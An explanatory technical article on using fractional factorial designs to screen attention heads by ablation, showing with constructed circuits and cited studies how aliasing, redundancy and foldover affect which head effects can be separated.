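# Fractional factorial designs and effect aliasing when screening many attention heads

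## Attention-head ablation as a factorial experiment

A factorial experiment varies several factors at once and records the result for every combination of their settings. Ronald Fisher and his colleagues developed the method in the 1920s for agricultural trials, with factors such as fertiliser and crop variety. With k factors that each have two settings, the full experiment takes 2^k runs. A fractional factorial design runs only a planned subset of these, so some effects become impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing.

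A language model contains hundreds of attention heads. Researchers usually learn which of them a task depends on by switching some off and measuring how far performance falls. Some heads matter only together, and finding every such combination would require a run for every subset of heads, which is a full factorial experiment.

No published study seems to have applied a standard fractional factorial design to attention heads. The closest work is *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026), which tested a planned half of the sixteen combinations of four coding-agent components. Several groups ablate random subsets of heads in whole models, and the algebra of fractional designs also determines which effects their results can separate.

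### What a head is and how to remove it

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Attention heads are parallel units within a layer that move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, forms a weighted sum of vectors from them, and adds the result to the stream. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) therefore writes the output of an attention layer as a sum over its heads, and removing a head means removing one term.

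*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) ablates heads by giving each one a gate ξᵢ. The layer's output becomes the sum of ξᵢhᵢWᵢ over its heads, where hᵢ is the vector that head i computes and Wᵢ is the head's slice of the layer's output matrix. A gate of 1 leaves the head unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes its contribution at every token position. The model's weights don't change.

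Zero ablation replaces a head's output with an arbitrary value. Wang and colleagues suspected that later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. This removes information that varies across the reference prompts and preserves what they share. Their task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John handed a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The reference prompts kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, so an ablated head could still signal where a name belonged but not which name it was. A third method, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt drawn at random.

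The choice of replacement value greatly affects the measured loss. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) measured the loss from ablating individual heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, on the same name task. They compared each method with the constant replacement that causes the least loss. For the median component, the loss was about three times this minimum with mean ablation, between five and six times with resample ablation, and nine times with zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the excess to what they call spoofing, in which a bad replacement value deletes information and also inserts false information that later layers then process. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) still use zero ablation in *Thinking Sparks!* because they want to know whether performance depends on a group of heads at all. They grant that mean ablation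 is often better for reconstructing a circuit on tightly controlled prompts.

In a factorial experiment, "ablated" has to mean the same replacement of a head's output in every run, and every estimated effect is an effect of that replacement.

### Factors, runs and damage

Each head is a factor with two settings, kept and ablated. A mask lists the heads to ablate, and a run is one evaluation of the model under one mask on a fixed set of prompts.

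There are two common ways to write a mask as numbers. In the 0/1 coding, 1 means ablated and 0 means kept. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this coding for its masks. The gates in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* use 0 for an ablated head instead, so signs do not carry over between the two papers. In the −1/+1 coding, +1 means ablated and −1 means kept. Here, lowercase letters stand for 0/1 settings and capitals for −1/+1 settings, so for a head A, A = 2a − 1, or a = (1 + A)/2. *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a chapter on experimental design, presents the same three-factor experiment in both codings. It switches to −1/+1 to work out aliasing because any column times itself is then a column of ones, which makes multiplying columns very simple.

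A zero- or mean-ablated model gives the same output for the same prompts every time, apart from numerical error, whereas two plots of land with the same fertiliser give different yields in a field trial. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, repeated three complete ablation experiments and obtained result files that were byte-identical except for the timestamp. Repeating a run therefore adds no information, and the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts, which a researcher can check by splitting them. When Huang ranked all the heads of GPT-2 small on two separate halves of a prompt set, the rankings had a correlation of 0.974.

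The response is damage, defined as the intact model's performance minus its performance under the mask. For the name task, performance is usually the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the wrong one. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for intact GPT-2 small over 100,000 prompts. Huang uses the log-probability of the correct continuation instead. Damage can be negative. When Park and colleagues zeroed a group of heads that their analysis had linked to reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter model, the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 40.0 to 53.3.

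### What ablating one head at a time measures

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its 144 heads have about 2 × 10^43 subsets. Bair and colleagues count 1,024 heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which gives about 1.8 × 10^308 subsets. Even a shortlist of 20 heads has more than a million subsets.

Most studies therefore start with one-at-a-time ablation, which ablates each head alone and compares the result with the intact model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the method and gives the number of runs as L × H for L layers of H heads. Adding one run of the intact model brings the total to 145 for GPT-2 small and 1,025 for Llama 3.1 8B. These runs need only modest compute. Huang's whole analysis of GPT-2 small took 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor.

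Each one-at-a-time effect is the difference between two runs, and it measures the damage from losing one head while every other head still works. No run in the series ablates two heads, so the data don't show what happens when two are missing. Kadem and Zheng point out that when two components do the same job, removing either one has a small effect, which suggests that neither matters, but removing both has a large effect. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* cites the same concern, that two components may help only in combination, as its reason for using a factorial design. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris warn in their post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!"

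A greedy search permanently ablates the head whose removal does the most damage, tests all the others again, and repeats. Bair and colleagues used 5,120 runs for five rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. The search detects interactions with heads it has already removed. However, if two heads are interchangeable, ablating either one does no damage in any round while the other remains in place.

### Two constructed circuits with the same main effects

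Two invented circuits show how far one-at-a-time results can mislead, and that averages over many runs also miss something. Each circuit has two heads, A and B, and the largest possible damage in each is d = 4 logits.

Let a and b equal 1 when the first and second heads are ablated and 0 otherwise, and let d be the full damage to the task. In the redundant pair, either head is enough for the task, so damage appears only when both are ablated, and damage = d·a·b. In the serial pair, the task needs both heads, as when one head marks a word and another copies it. Ablating either one causes the full damage, so damage = d·(a + b − ab). The full experiment has four runs, one for each combination of a and b.

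| Heads ablated | A | B | Damage, redundant pair | Damage, serial pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | +1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |
| B only | −1 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| A and B | +1 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

One-at-a-time ablation uses the first three rows, which give effects of 0 and 0 for the redundant pair and 4 and 4 for the serial pair. A researcher who stopped there would discard both heads of the redundant pair. For the serial pair, they might add the effects and expect damage of 8 from losing both heads, when the true figure is 4.

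A head's main effect is the average damage over all runs that ablate it minus the average damage over all runs that keep it. For head A, this is (0 + 4)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 2 in the redundant pair and (4 + 4)/2 − (0 + 4)/2 = 2 in the serial pair. Head B has the same values by symmetry. The two circuits therefore have identical main effects, even though their logic is opposite and one-at-a-time ablation can tell them apart.

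Only the interaction distinguishes the redundant pair from the serial pair. An interaction is the part of the damage from ablating several heads together that the sum of their separate effects does not explain. In the −1/+1 coding, the interaction of A and B is half the difference between the effect of A with B ablated and the effect of A with B kept. In the redundant pair, ablating A adds 4 to the damage with B ablated and 0 with B kept, so the interaction is (4 − 0)/2 = +2. In the serial pair, it adds 0 with B ablated and 4 with B kept, so the interaction is −2. One can also calculate the interaction by multiplying columns A and B row by row, then subtracting the average damage where the product is −1 from the average where it is +1.

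Written as equations in both codings, the circuits look like this:

| Circuit | 0/1 coding | −1/+1 coding |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | 4ab | 1 + A + B + AB |
| Serial pair | 4a + 4b − 4ab | 3 + A + B − AB |

The −1/+1 coefficients are half the effects, since going from kept to ablated is a step of 2. In the 0/1 coding, the coefficient of a alone is the one-at-a-time effect. The main effect equals that coefficient plus half the coefficient of ab, which gives 0 + 4/2 = 2 for the redundant pair and 4 − 4/2 = 2 for the serial pair. It therefore matters which coding a published "head effect" comes from, because the same data for the redundant pair give head A a one-at-a-time effect of 0 and a main effect of 2.

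For a single pair of heads, running the fourth row, in which both are ablated, is enough to show whether they interact. MacLeod and colleagues suggest the same check for larger groups, comparing the damage from ablating the whole group with the sum of the single-head damages. A mismatch proves that some heads in the group interact, but not which ones. A match is weaker evidence that none do, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Redundancy does occur in practice, as the circuit described by Wang and colleagues contains backup heads that take over when others fail.

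The performance measure can also create an interaction that the heads do not have. Suppose (again an invented case) that two heads contribute 2 logits each and simply add. On a prompt where the intact logit difference is 3, ablating either head leaves 1 and ablating both leaves −1, so the model gives the wrong answer only when both are gone. Judged by accuracy, the heads appear to be a redundant pair. On a prompt where the intact difference is 1, ablating either head brings it to −1, so they appear to be a serial pair. Huang found that GPT-2 small scored 99.5% on a copying task, where large losses of confidence can leave every answer unchanged, and 0.0% on simple additions, where accuracy cannot fall any further. A continuous measure such as the logit difference avoids the threshold between right and wrong answers, but heads that add on one scale need not add on another.

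### Many redundant heads

Now let m heads do the same job, any one of which suffices. Damage d appears only when all of them are missing. In the 0/1 coding, damage is d times the product of all m settings, a single term. Substituting (1 + A)/2 for a, and likewise for the other heads, gives

damage = (d/2^m) · (1 + A)(1 + B)(1 + C)···

Multiplying out the brackets gives a constant term and one term for each head, each pair, each triple, and so on up to the product of all m capitals. Every term has the same coefficient, d/2^m. For example, with three heads and d = 4, damage = 0.5 · (1 + A + B + C + AB + AC + BC + ABC).

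Among m redundant heads, the interaction of all m is exactly as large as any main effect. This violates an assumption that fractional designs rely on heavily. Experimenters usually expect effects to shrink as their order increases, with main effects larger than two-factor interactions, and two-factor interactions larger than three-factor ones. A design can then let a main effect share its column with a high-order interaction, because the interaction is assumed to be close to zero.

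High-order interactions also far outnumber main effects, and as the group grows they account for most of the variation in damage. Across all subsets of the group, main effects account for m/(2^m − 1) of that variation, which is the most that a purely additive model can explain.

| Redundant heads (m) | Each coefficient, for d = 4 | Effects apart from the constant | Variation due to main effects |
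|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 7 | 43% |
| 5 | 0.125 | 31 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1,023 | 1% |

With ten redundant heads, the model's ability to do the task may depend entirely on the group. But each coefficient is only four thousandths of a logit, because of the 1,024 subsets that could be ablated, only the full set of ten does any damage. Variation between prompts would easily hide an effect that small.

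A serial chain of m heads, in which every head is necessary, has coefficients of the same size, d/2^m, at every order above the constant. Their signs alternate, with plus for single heads, minus for pairs and plus for triples. The chain therefore has the same main effects and three-head interactions as the redundant group. The two differ in the sign of the interactions among even numbers of heads, starting with pairs.

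### Effect sparsity and heredity

A fraction of the runs cannot determine all 2^k coefficients, so every fractional design needs assumptions about which coefficients are likely to be large. Two such assumptions are standard.

Effect sparsity is the assumption that only a few effects are large. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) cites it as a justification for using a fractional design. There is some evidence for it in attention heads. Bair and colleagues found that ablating two heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 35 points. However, they assume that few *heads* matter, and they also need the effects of those heads to be roughly additive. Without additivity, a few important heads can produce many important effects. For example, five redundant heads out of 1,024 produce 31 equal effects in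 the −1/+1 coding.

Additivity seems to hold for some tasks and not others. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) fitted models with and without pair terms and tested them on held-out interventions. For refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B, the additive model explained 98.3% of the variation on a limited set of interventions, and adding pair terms did not detectably improve it. For the name task in GPT-2 small, the fitted model needed pair terms. The most useful was the one between the heads that copy the correct name to the output and the heads that suppress it.

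Heredity is the assumption that an interaction is large only if at least one of its heads has a large main effect. It saves a lot of work because the search for interactions can skip every pair of heads that both look unimportant alone. If "main effect" means the coefficient of a single head, whether heredity holds can depend on the coding. It fails for the redundant pair in the 0/1 coding, where the pair is 4ab, which has no single-head terms, but it holds in the −1/+1 coding, where the same circuit is 1 + A + B + AB.

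The reverse also happens. In a constructed example, the outputs of two heads cancel, so removing either head alone disturbs the later layers, but removing both does no harm. If the damage is 4 when exactly one head is missing, the equation in the 0/1 coding is 4a + 4b − 8ab, which satisfies heredity. In the −1/+1 coding it is 2 − 2AB, which violates heredity because both main effects are zero.

If a researcher ablates heads one at a time and then looks for interactions only in pairs where ablating at least one of the heads alone did damage, the screen relies on heredity in the 0/1 coding and will miss the redundant pair. Screening by main effects averaged over all subsets relies on heredity in the −1/+1 coding instead, so it keeps the redundant pair but misses the cancelling pair.

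## Resolution III: three heads in four runs, seven heads in eight

A full experiment on three heads takes eight runs. *The fractional replication of factorial arrangements* (Finney, 1943, though later authors usually date it to 1945) introduced fractional designs, which use only some of the runs. Half of the three-head experiment takes four runs, which is small enough to work through by hand, and it already produces the errors that matter for circuits.

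### Half of the runs for three heads

The three-head design uses the four combinations of heads A and B in the −1/+1 coding and sets head C to their product, C = AB. Head C is then ablated when A and B have the same setting and kept when they differ. Statisticians call a rule like C = AB a generator.

| Heads ablated | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
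| A only | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| B only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| A, B and C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Columns C and AB are identical, so the main effect of C is aliased with the interaction of A and B, and their shared estimate is the sum of the two effects.

The aliases also follow from algebra, without printing any columns. Let I stand for a column of +1s. Any column times itself is I, so multiplying both sides of C = AB by C gives

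I = ABC.

The defining relation of the design is I = ABC. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = BC, because the two As cancel. Likewise, B = AC and C = AB, so each main effect is aliased with one pair interaction. The three-head interaction ABC has the same sign in every run, so it cannot be separated from the overall average.

Box and Hunter (1961), in *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I*, introduced resolution to grade designs by how badly they alias effects. In a design of resolution R, no effect of p factors is aliased with an effect of fewer than R − p factors. At resolution III, main effects are not aliased with each other but can be aliased with pair interactions.

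A design's resolution equals the length of the shortest word in its defining relation, where a word is a product such as ABC. Word length matters because multiplying a word by one of its letters removes that letter, so a three-letter word aliases each of its heads with the interaction of the other two. Beder and Diestelkamp (2015), in *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs*, credit both the definition of resolution and the shortest-word rule to Box and Hunter.

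### An idle head that seems to matter

Suppose A and B are the redundant pair from the earlier constructed example, with d = 4 logits, and C is a head that has no effect on the task. Only the last run ablates both A and B, so the four damages are 0, 0, 0 and 4.

Each head is ablated in the last run and in one other, so all three have the same estimated effect, (0 + 4)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 2. The true main effects of A, B and C are 2, 2 and 0, so C's estimate comes entirely from the interaction between A and B.

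No analysis can identify the circuit from these runs alone, because three other circuits predict the same damages of 0, 0, 0 and 4. A and C could be the redundant pair with B idle, B and C could be the pair with A idle, or all three heads could be redundant with each other.

More prompts would make the estimate of 2 more precise, but it would still be the sum of two effects. Sengupta (2026) makes the same point in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, about a fractional experiment on five changes to a small language model. He trained 16 of the 32 combinations, each with two random seeds, and notes that the repeats measure variation between runs but cannot separate aliased effects.

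The intact model is not among the four runs, but a researcher needs it anyway to calculate damage, and it also provides a partial check. If the three heads' effects were additive, the four runs would fit damage = 1 + A + B + C. Setting all three to −1 gives a predicted damage of −2 for the intact model, whose damage is 0 by definition. Like the group check described earlier, the gap of 2 shows that there is an interaction but not which heads are involved, because it equals the sum of the three pair interactions minus the three-head interaction.

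### An idle head that seems harmful

The other half of the experiment uses the generator C = −AB, so its defining relation is I = −ABC. Its runs are the intact model and the three ways of ablating two heads.

| Heads ablated | A | B | C | Damage, redundant pair A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A and C | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| B and C | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| A and B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 4 |

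The estimates for heads A and B are again 2. The estimate for C is now (0 + 0)/2 − (0 + 4)/2 = −2, as if ablating it improved the model by 2 logits, even though C is idle.

This mistake is harder to catch because the intact model is already one of the four runs. An additive circuit in which A and B each contribute 2 logits and C contributes −2 fits all four damages exactly. A fifth run that ablates C alone would reveal the mistake, because the additive circuit predicts a damage of −2 and the true value is 0.

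A serial pair reverses the signs, because its interaction is −2. With C idle in every case, the estimates are as follows.

| Circuit | Half used | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant pair | C = AB | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Redundant pair | C = −AB | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Serial pair | C = AB | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Serial pair | C = −AB | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sign the researcher chose before the experiment therefore determines whether an idle head seems useful or harmful. Running both halves gives the full experiment. For the redundant pair, the average of the two estimates for C is C's true main effect, 0, and half their difference is the interaction of A and B, 2.

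Using four runs instead of eight saves too little to justify this much ambiguity. *Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (2009), the online edition of an older paper on crop trials, describes fractional designs as of little use with fewer than five factors. They save more runs as the number of factors grows.

### Seven heads in eight runs

Seven heads have 128 subsets. To test the heads in eight runs, write down all eight combinations of A, B and C, and set the other four heads by

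D = AB, E = AC, F = BC, G = ABC.

Box and Hunter give this design as a one-sixteenth fraction, written 2^(7−4). The table also shows the damage for two constructed circuits, both with d = 4. In one, heads A and B are redundant with each other, and in the other, heads A, B and C are. All remaining heads are idle.

| Heads ablated | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Damage, A and B redundant | Damage, A, B and C redundant |
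|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, E, F | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| A, F, G | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| B, E, G | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, D | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 4 | 0 |
| C, D, G | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, E | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, F | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 0 | 0 |
| all seven | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 4 | 4 |

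The four generators give the words ABD, ACE, BCF and ABCG. Each of these columns is constant, so any product of them is constant and also belongs in the defining relation. For example, BCF times ABCG is AFG, because B and C cancel. The four words and their products make 15 words in total: seven with three letters, seven with four, and one with all seven. The shortest words have three letters, so the design has resolution III.

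The three-letter words that contain A are ABD, ACE and AFG. Multiplying each by A gives BD, CE and FG, the pair interactions that share A's column. Repeating this for the other heads gives the full list.

| Head | Pair interactions in the same column |
|---|---|
| A | BD, CE, FG |
| B | AD, CF, EG |
| C | AE, BF, DG |
| D | AB, CG, EF |
| E | AC, BG, DF |
| F | AG, BC, DE |
| G | AF, BE, CD |

Each of the 21 pairs appears exactly once, so an interaction between two heads distorts the estimate for exactly one other head. The words with four or more letters add interactions of three or more heads. Each estimate is the sum of 16 effects: one main effect, three pair interactions and twelve higher-order interactions.

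In *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications*, Chang and Li (2026) classify this design as a geometric Plackett–Burman design, in which any two effects are either completely separate or completely aliased. Other Plackett–Burman designs have partial aliasing, where the estimate of one effect includes a fixed fraction of another.

For the redundant pair A and B, the estimates are 2 for A, B and D, and 0 for C, E, F and G. The design correctly rules out four of the five idle heads but wrongly includes D. Both runs that ablate A and B together also ablate D, so D gets the same estimate as they do. If the researcher had assigned the letters differently, another idle head would have taken D's place.

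The three redundant heads, A, B and C, give a worse result. Only the last run, which ablates all seven heads, does any damage, so every head has an estimated effect of 4/4 − 0 = 1. The true main effects are 1 for A, B and C and 0 for the rest, so the estimates don't distinguish the four heads that have no effect from the three that do.

Reversing the signs of the generators gives 16 versions of the design, which together cover all 128 subsets. Only the version with D = −AB, E = −AC, F = −BC and G = ABC includes the intact model. In that version, every pair interaction enters the estimates with a minus sign, so the redundant pair A and B gives D an estimate of −2. This makes D look harmful even though it is idle, which is a drawback of choosing the version that contains the baseline.

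### A false positive in a chemical plant

Box and Hunter describe an industrial experiment with the same problem. A new manufacturing unit took far longer to filter its product than similar units elsewhere, and the staff had seven possible explanations. They tested all seven in eight runs, using a design equivalent to the one above but with different letters for the generated factors.

Filtration time fell by an estimated 22.8 minutes with slower addition of caustic soda, 16.6 with a higher temperature and 10.9 with well water instead of reservoir water. None of the other four estimates exceeded 3.4 minutes in either direction. The simplest reading was that three factors mattered, but each of the three shared its column with the interaction of the other two, so any two of them plus their interaction would explain the results equally well. Heads A, B and D have the same ambiguity.

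The experimenters then repeated the design with every setting reversed, a step called foldover, which separates main effects from pair interactions. The main effect of temperature was −0.4. The remaining −16.2 came from a group of three pair interactions. The most plausible was between well water and slow addition, with well water shortening filtration only when the caustic soda was added slowly.

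Box and Hunter noted that, even then, either of the other two interactions in the group could have produced the −16.2. Further runs at the plant, which changed only the water and the addition rate, cut filtration time to about forty minutes. After only the first eight runs, the plant would have had good reason to pay for heating, even though heating had almost no effect.

### Which claims about circuits fail

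The claim "this head matters" fails for D in the seven-head example. It would hold if the three pair interactions and the higher-order interactions in the head's column were negligible. Aliasing can also hide a head that matters. If D contributes 2 logits by itself while A and B are a serial pair, the estimate for D is 2 − 2 = 0, and the researcher wrongly discards D.

Concluding that a head is harmful requires the same assumption. Such heads may well exist. Kadem and Zheng review cases in which removing a head improved performance, and attribute them to interference or noise. But a negative estimate from a resolution III design is weak evidence that a head is harmful, because an interaction between two other heads can produce the same estimate.

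A direct comparison avoids this problem. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) looks for small sets of heads whose joint removal raises accuracy, choosing the heads on one set of data and measuring the gain on another. The gain is the difference in accuracy between the model with those heads ablated and the intact model, so it doesn't include the effect of ablating any other head. This supports a claim about the set as a whole, but not about each head in it.

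The claim "these heads form the circuit" requires the strongest assumption, that all 21 pair interactions and all higher-order interactions are negligible. In the example, the proposed circuit would be A, B and D, and two simple checks would appear to confirm it. Ablating all three does the full damage of 4, and ablating the other four heads does none. To find out that D is idle, the researcher has to ablate A and B while keeping D, which none of the eight runs does.

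A resolution III design assumes that interactions of three or more factors are small and, more strongly, that pairs do not interact. Box and Hunter defend the first assumption on the grounds that responses tend to vary smoothly with quantities such as temperature, or that the two versions of a factor are similar. Ablating a head, however, is not a small step along a smooth scale. A redundant pair of heads badly violates the second assumption, because its interaction equals each of its main effects.

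Measurements on real heads show interactions of both signs. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output of GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Redundant heads produce this kind of excess, which can make idle heads appear to have an effect in a resolution III design.

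The joint damage from ablating two heads can also be less than the sum of their separate damages. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablated all 15 pairs among six heads of a model that classifies sprays of particles. For one pair, the separate damages added up to 2.244, but the joint damage was only 0.732. The paper calls this redundancy, although in the terms used here the pair behaves more like a serial pair. Its interaction in the −1/+1 coding is half the shortfall, or −0.756. If these two heads were A and B in the four-run design with C = AB, an idle head C would have an estimated effect of −0.756. Removing C would seem to help the model slightly more than removing both A and B hurts it.

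Larger groups of heads also vary in how closely their separate effects add up to the joint effect. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated ten heads together and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. For one kind of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the joint shift was 0.963 times the sum of the separate shifts. For two other kinds, it was between 1.27 and 1.48 times the sum. Even a ratio near 1 may hide interactions that cancel, and a resolution III design could mix these into the estimates for different heads, where they would no longer cancel.

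Some apparent interactions come from the performance measure, as in the earlier example of judging by accuracy. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), ablating a group of 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B, a model that takes images and text, changed some answers. For 85.5% of those answers, ablating any single head was not enough. Ablating single heads still shifted the logit margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so many of these heads may make partial contributions that add up to a changed answer. A screen that counted changed answers would attribute this apparent interaction to other heads. Measuring the logit margin instead would still not separate the effect of an idle head from the interaction between two truly redundant heads.

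## Resolution IV and V: separating heads from pairs, and the cost for a whole model

In the seven-head design, every head shares its column with three pair interactions. Repeating the eight runs with every setting reversed, for a total of 16 runs, removes these interactions from the estimates of the main effects. The engineers at the chemical plant used this method, called a foldover.

### Why reversing every setting works

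Reversing a run means ablating the heads it kept and keeping the heads it ablated. In the −1/+1 coding, this changes the sign of each head's entry but leaves the entry for a pair unchanged, because (−A)(−B) = AB. In general, reversal multiplies the product of r heads' entries by (−1)^r, so the product changes sign only when r is odd.

Take head D. Leaving aside interactions of three or more heads, the two sets of eight runs estimate

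original runs: D + AB + CG + EF

reversed runs: D − AB − CG − EF

The average of the two estimates is the main effect of D, and half their difference is the sum of the three pair interactions. When heads A and B are the redundant pair from before, with d = 4 logits, the estimates for D are 2 and −2. Their average is 0, which is correct because D is idle. Half their difference is 2, so at least one of the pairs AB, CG and EF interacts.

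Three-head interactions change sign with the main effects, so foldover can't remove them. When A, B and C are all redundant with each other, the original eight runs give every head an estimate of 1. The reversed runs give 1 for A, B, C and G, and −1 for D, E and F. Averaging the two sets brings the estimates for D, E and F to 0, but G keeps its false estimate of 1 because it shares a column with the interaction ABC.

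### The same trick in Shapley estimation

Researchers who explain a model's predictions have used this pairing for years, but a general proof of why it works came only in 2026. They usually estimate Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, a player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins a group of other players, with every group size given equal weight. When explaining predictions, the players are usually input features, such as words or image patches. An exact calculation needs all 2^k subsets of the k players, so programs evaluate a sample. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) describes this sampling problem as closely related to fractional factorial design.

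Covert and Lee found in 2021 that sampling each subset together with its complement greatly improves estimates. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) gives the usual explanation, that the values of a subset and its complement are negatively correlated, so their errors partly cancel. In *Shapley Values*, Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved that paired sampling gives exact Shapley values when no interaction involves more than two players. *PolySHAP* (2026) showed that, on paired data, an additive model gives the same Shapley values as a model with pair terms. It conjectured that this pattern continues at higher orders, so that a third-order fit would match a fourth-order one.

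Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, proved the conjecture with the algebra of foldover. They split any function f of a subset S into two parts:

odd part = (f(S) − f(complement of S)) / 2

even part = (f(S) + f(complement of S)) / 2

In the −1/+1 coding, the odd part contains the main effects and the interactions among three, five or any larger odd number of heads, and the even part contains the rest. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. With paired subsets, the least-squares fit splits into two separate problems, one for each part, so the even part can't affect the Shapley estimates.

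A head's Shapley value, however, includes its main effect plus a share of each odd-order interaction that involves the head. It equals twice the sum of the odd-order coefficients that involve the head, each divided by the number of heads in its term. With three redundant heads and d = 4, every coefficient is 0.5. Each head's main effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1, but its Shapley value is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5/3) = 4/3, and the three Shapley values add up to the full damage of 4.

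The drawback of pairing is that two evaluations provide only one equation for the odd part. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that this can increase the variance, although unpaired sampling did worse on every dataset in their comparison at 10,000 evaluations.

Fumagalli and colleagues also tested an estimator by Zhou and colleagues that uses a fractional factorial design and treats all interactions of five or more features as zero. It did very well on most models built from decision trees. On DistilBERT, a small language model that judged the sentiment of film reviews, its mean squared error was 1.6 × 10⁻³, about 35 times that of their own estimator. It also did badly on an image transformer. They attribute the difference to interactions of five or more features, which are negligible in the tree models but strong in the neural networks. The factors were words and image patches, so the result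 doesn't carry over directly to heads, but it is evidence against assuming that high-order interactions in a transformer are small.

### Eight heads in sixteen runs

The folded seven-head design has room for one more head. A column that is +1 in the original eight runs and −1 in the reversed eight is balanced against all the others, so an eighth head can use it without any extra runs. The result is a one-sixteenth fraction of the 256 subsets of eight heads, written 2^(8−4). With the letters rearranged, the same design comes from writing down all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D and setting

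E = BCD, F = ACD, G = ABC, H = ABD.

These generators give the words BCDE, ACDF, ABCG and ABDH. These four and their products make 15 words, 14 with four letters and one with all eight. The shortest words have four letters, so the design has resolution IV. Main effects are not aliased with pair interactions, but pair interactions are aliased with each other.

One run is the intact model and one ablates all eight heads. Each of the other 14 ablates exactly four heads:

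ABCG, ABDH, ABEF, ACDF, ACEH, ADEG, AFGH, BCDE, BCFH, BDFG, BEGH, CDGH, CEFG, DEFH.

In this design, the same 14 sets are also the four-letter words of the defining relation. Three of them, ABCG, ABDH and ABEF, contain both A and B, so AB shares a column with CG, DH and EF. The 28 pairs fall into seven such groups of four.

| Group | Pair interactions in the same column |
|---|---|
| 1 | AB, CG, DH, EF |
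| 2 | AC, BG, DF, EH |
| 3 | AD, BH, CF, EG |
| 4 | AE, BF, CH, DG |
| 5 | AF, BE, CD, GH |
| 6 | AG, BC, DE, FH |
| 7 | AH, BD, CE, FG |

For the redundant pair A and B, the design correctly estimates main effects of 2 for A, 2 for B and 0 for the six idle heads. The column for AB also gives 2. Four pairs share that column and can't be separated using these data, but heredity suggests AB because the other six heads have no main effects. This reasoning fails for heads whose outputs cancel, like the pair described earlier, because their main effects are also zero.

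Two interactions in the same group can also cancel each other out. In another constructed circuit, A and B are a redundant pair and C and G are a serial pair. Each pair can account for up to 4 logits of damage, and the damages add. The interaction is +2 for the redundant pair and −2 for the serial pair. AB and CG have the same sign in all 16 runs, so the two interactions cancel in every run and their shared estimate is 0. The estimates for the other six groups are also 0.

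None of the heads A, B, C and G contributes 2 logits independently, although their main effects are all 2. An additive circuit in which each head did so would fit all 16 damages exactly, including 0 for the intact model and 8 with everything ablated. But it predicts a damage of 2 from ablating either A or C alone, whereas ablating A alone does no damage and ablating C alone does 4. A single extra run that ablates only A or only C would reveal the error.

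Researchers can reduce this risk when they assign letters to heads. If they suspect that the heads within each of two particular pairs interact, they can put those pairs in different groups, for example by making them AB and CD rather than AB and CG. This only helps with interactions they already suspect.

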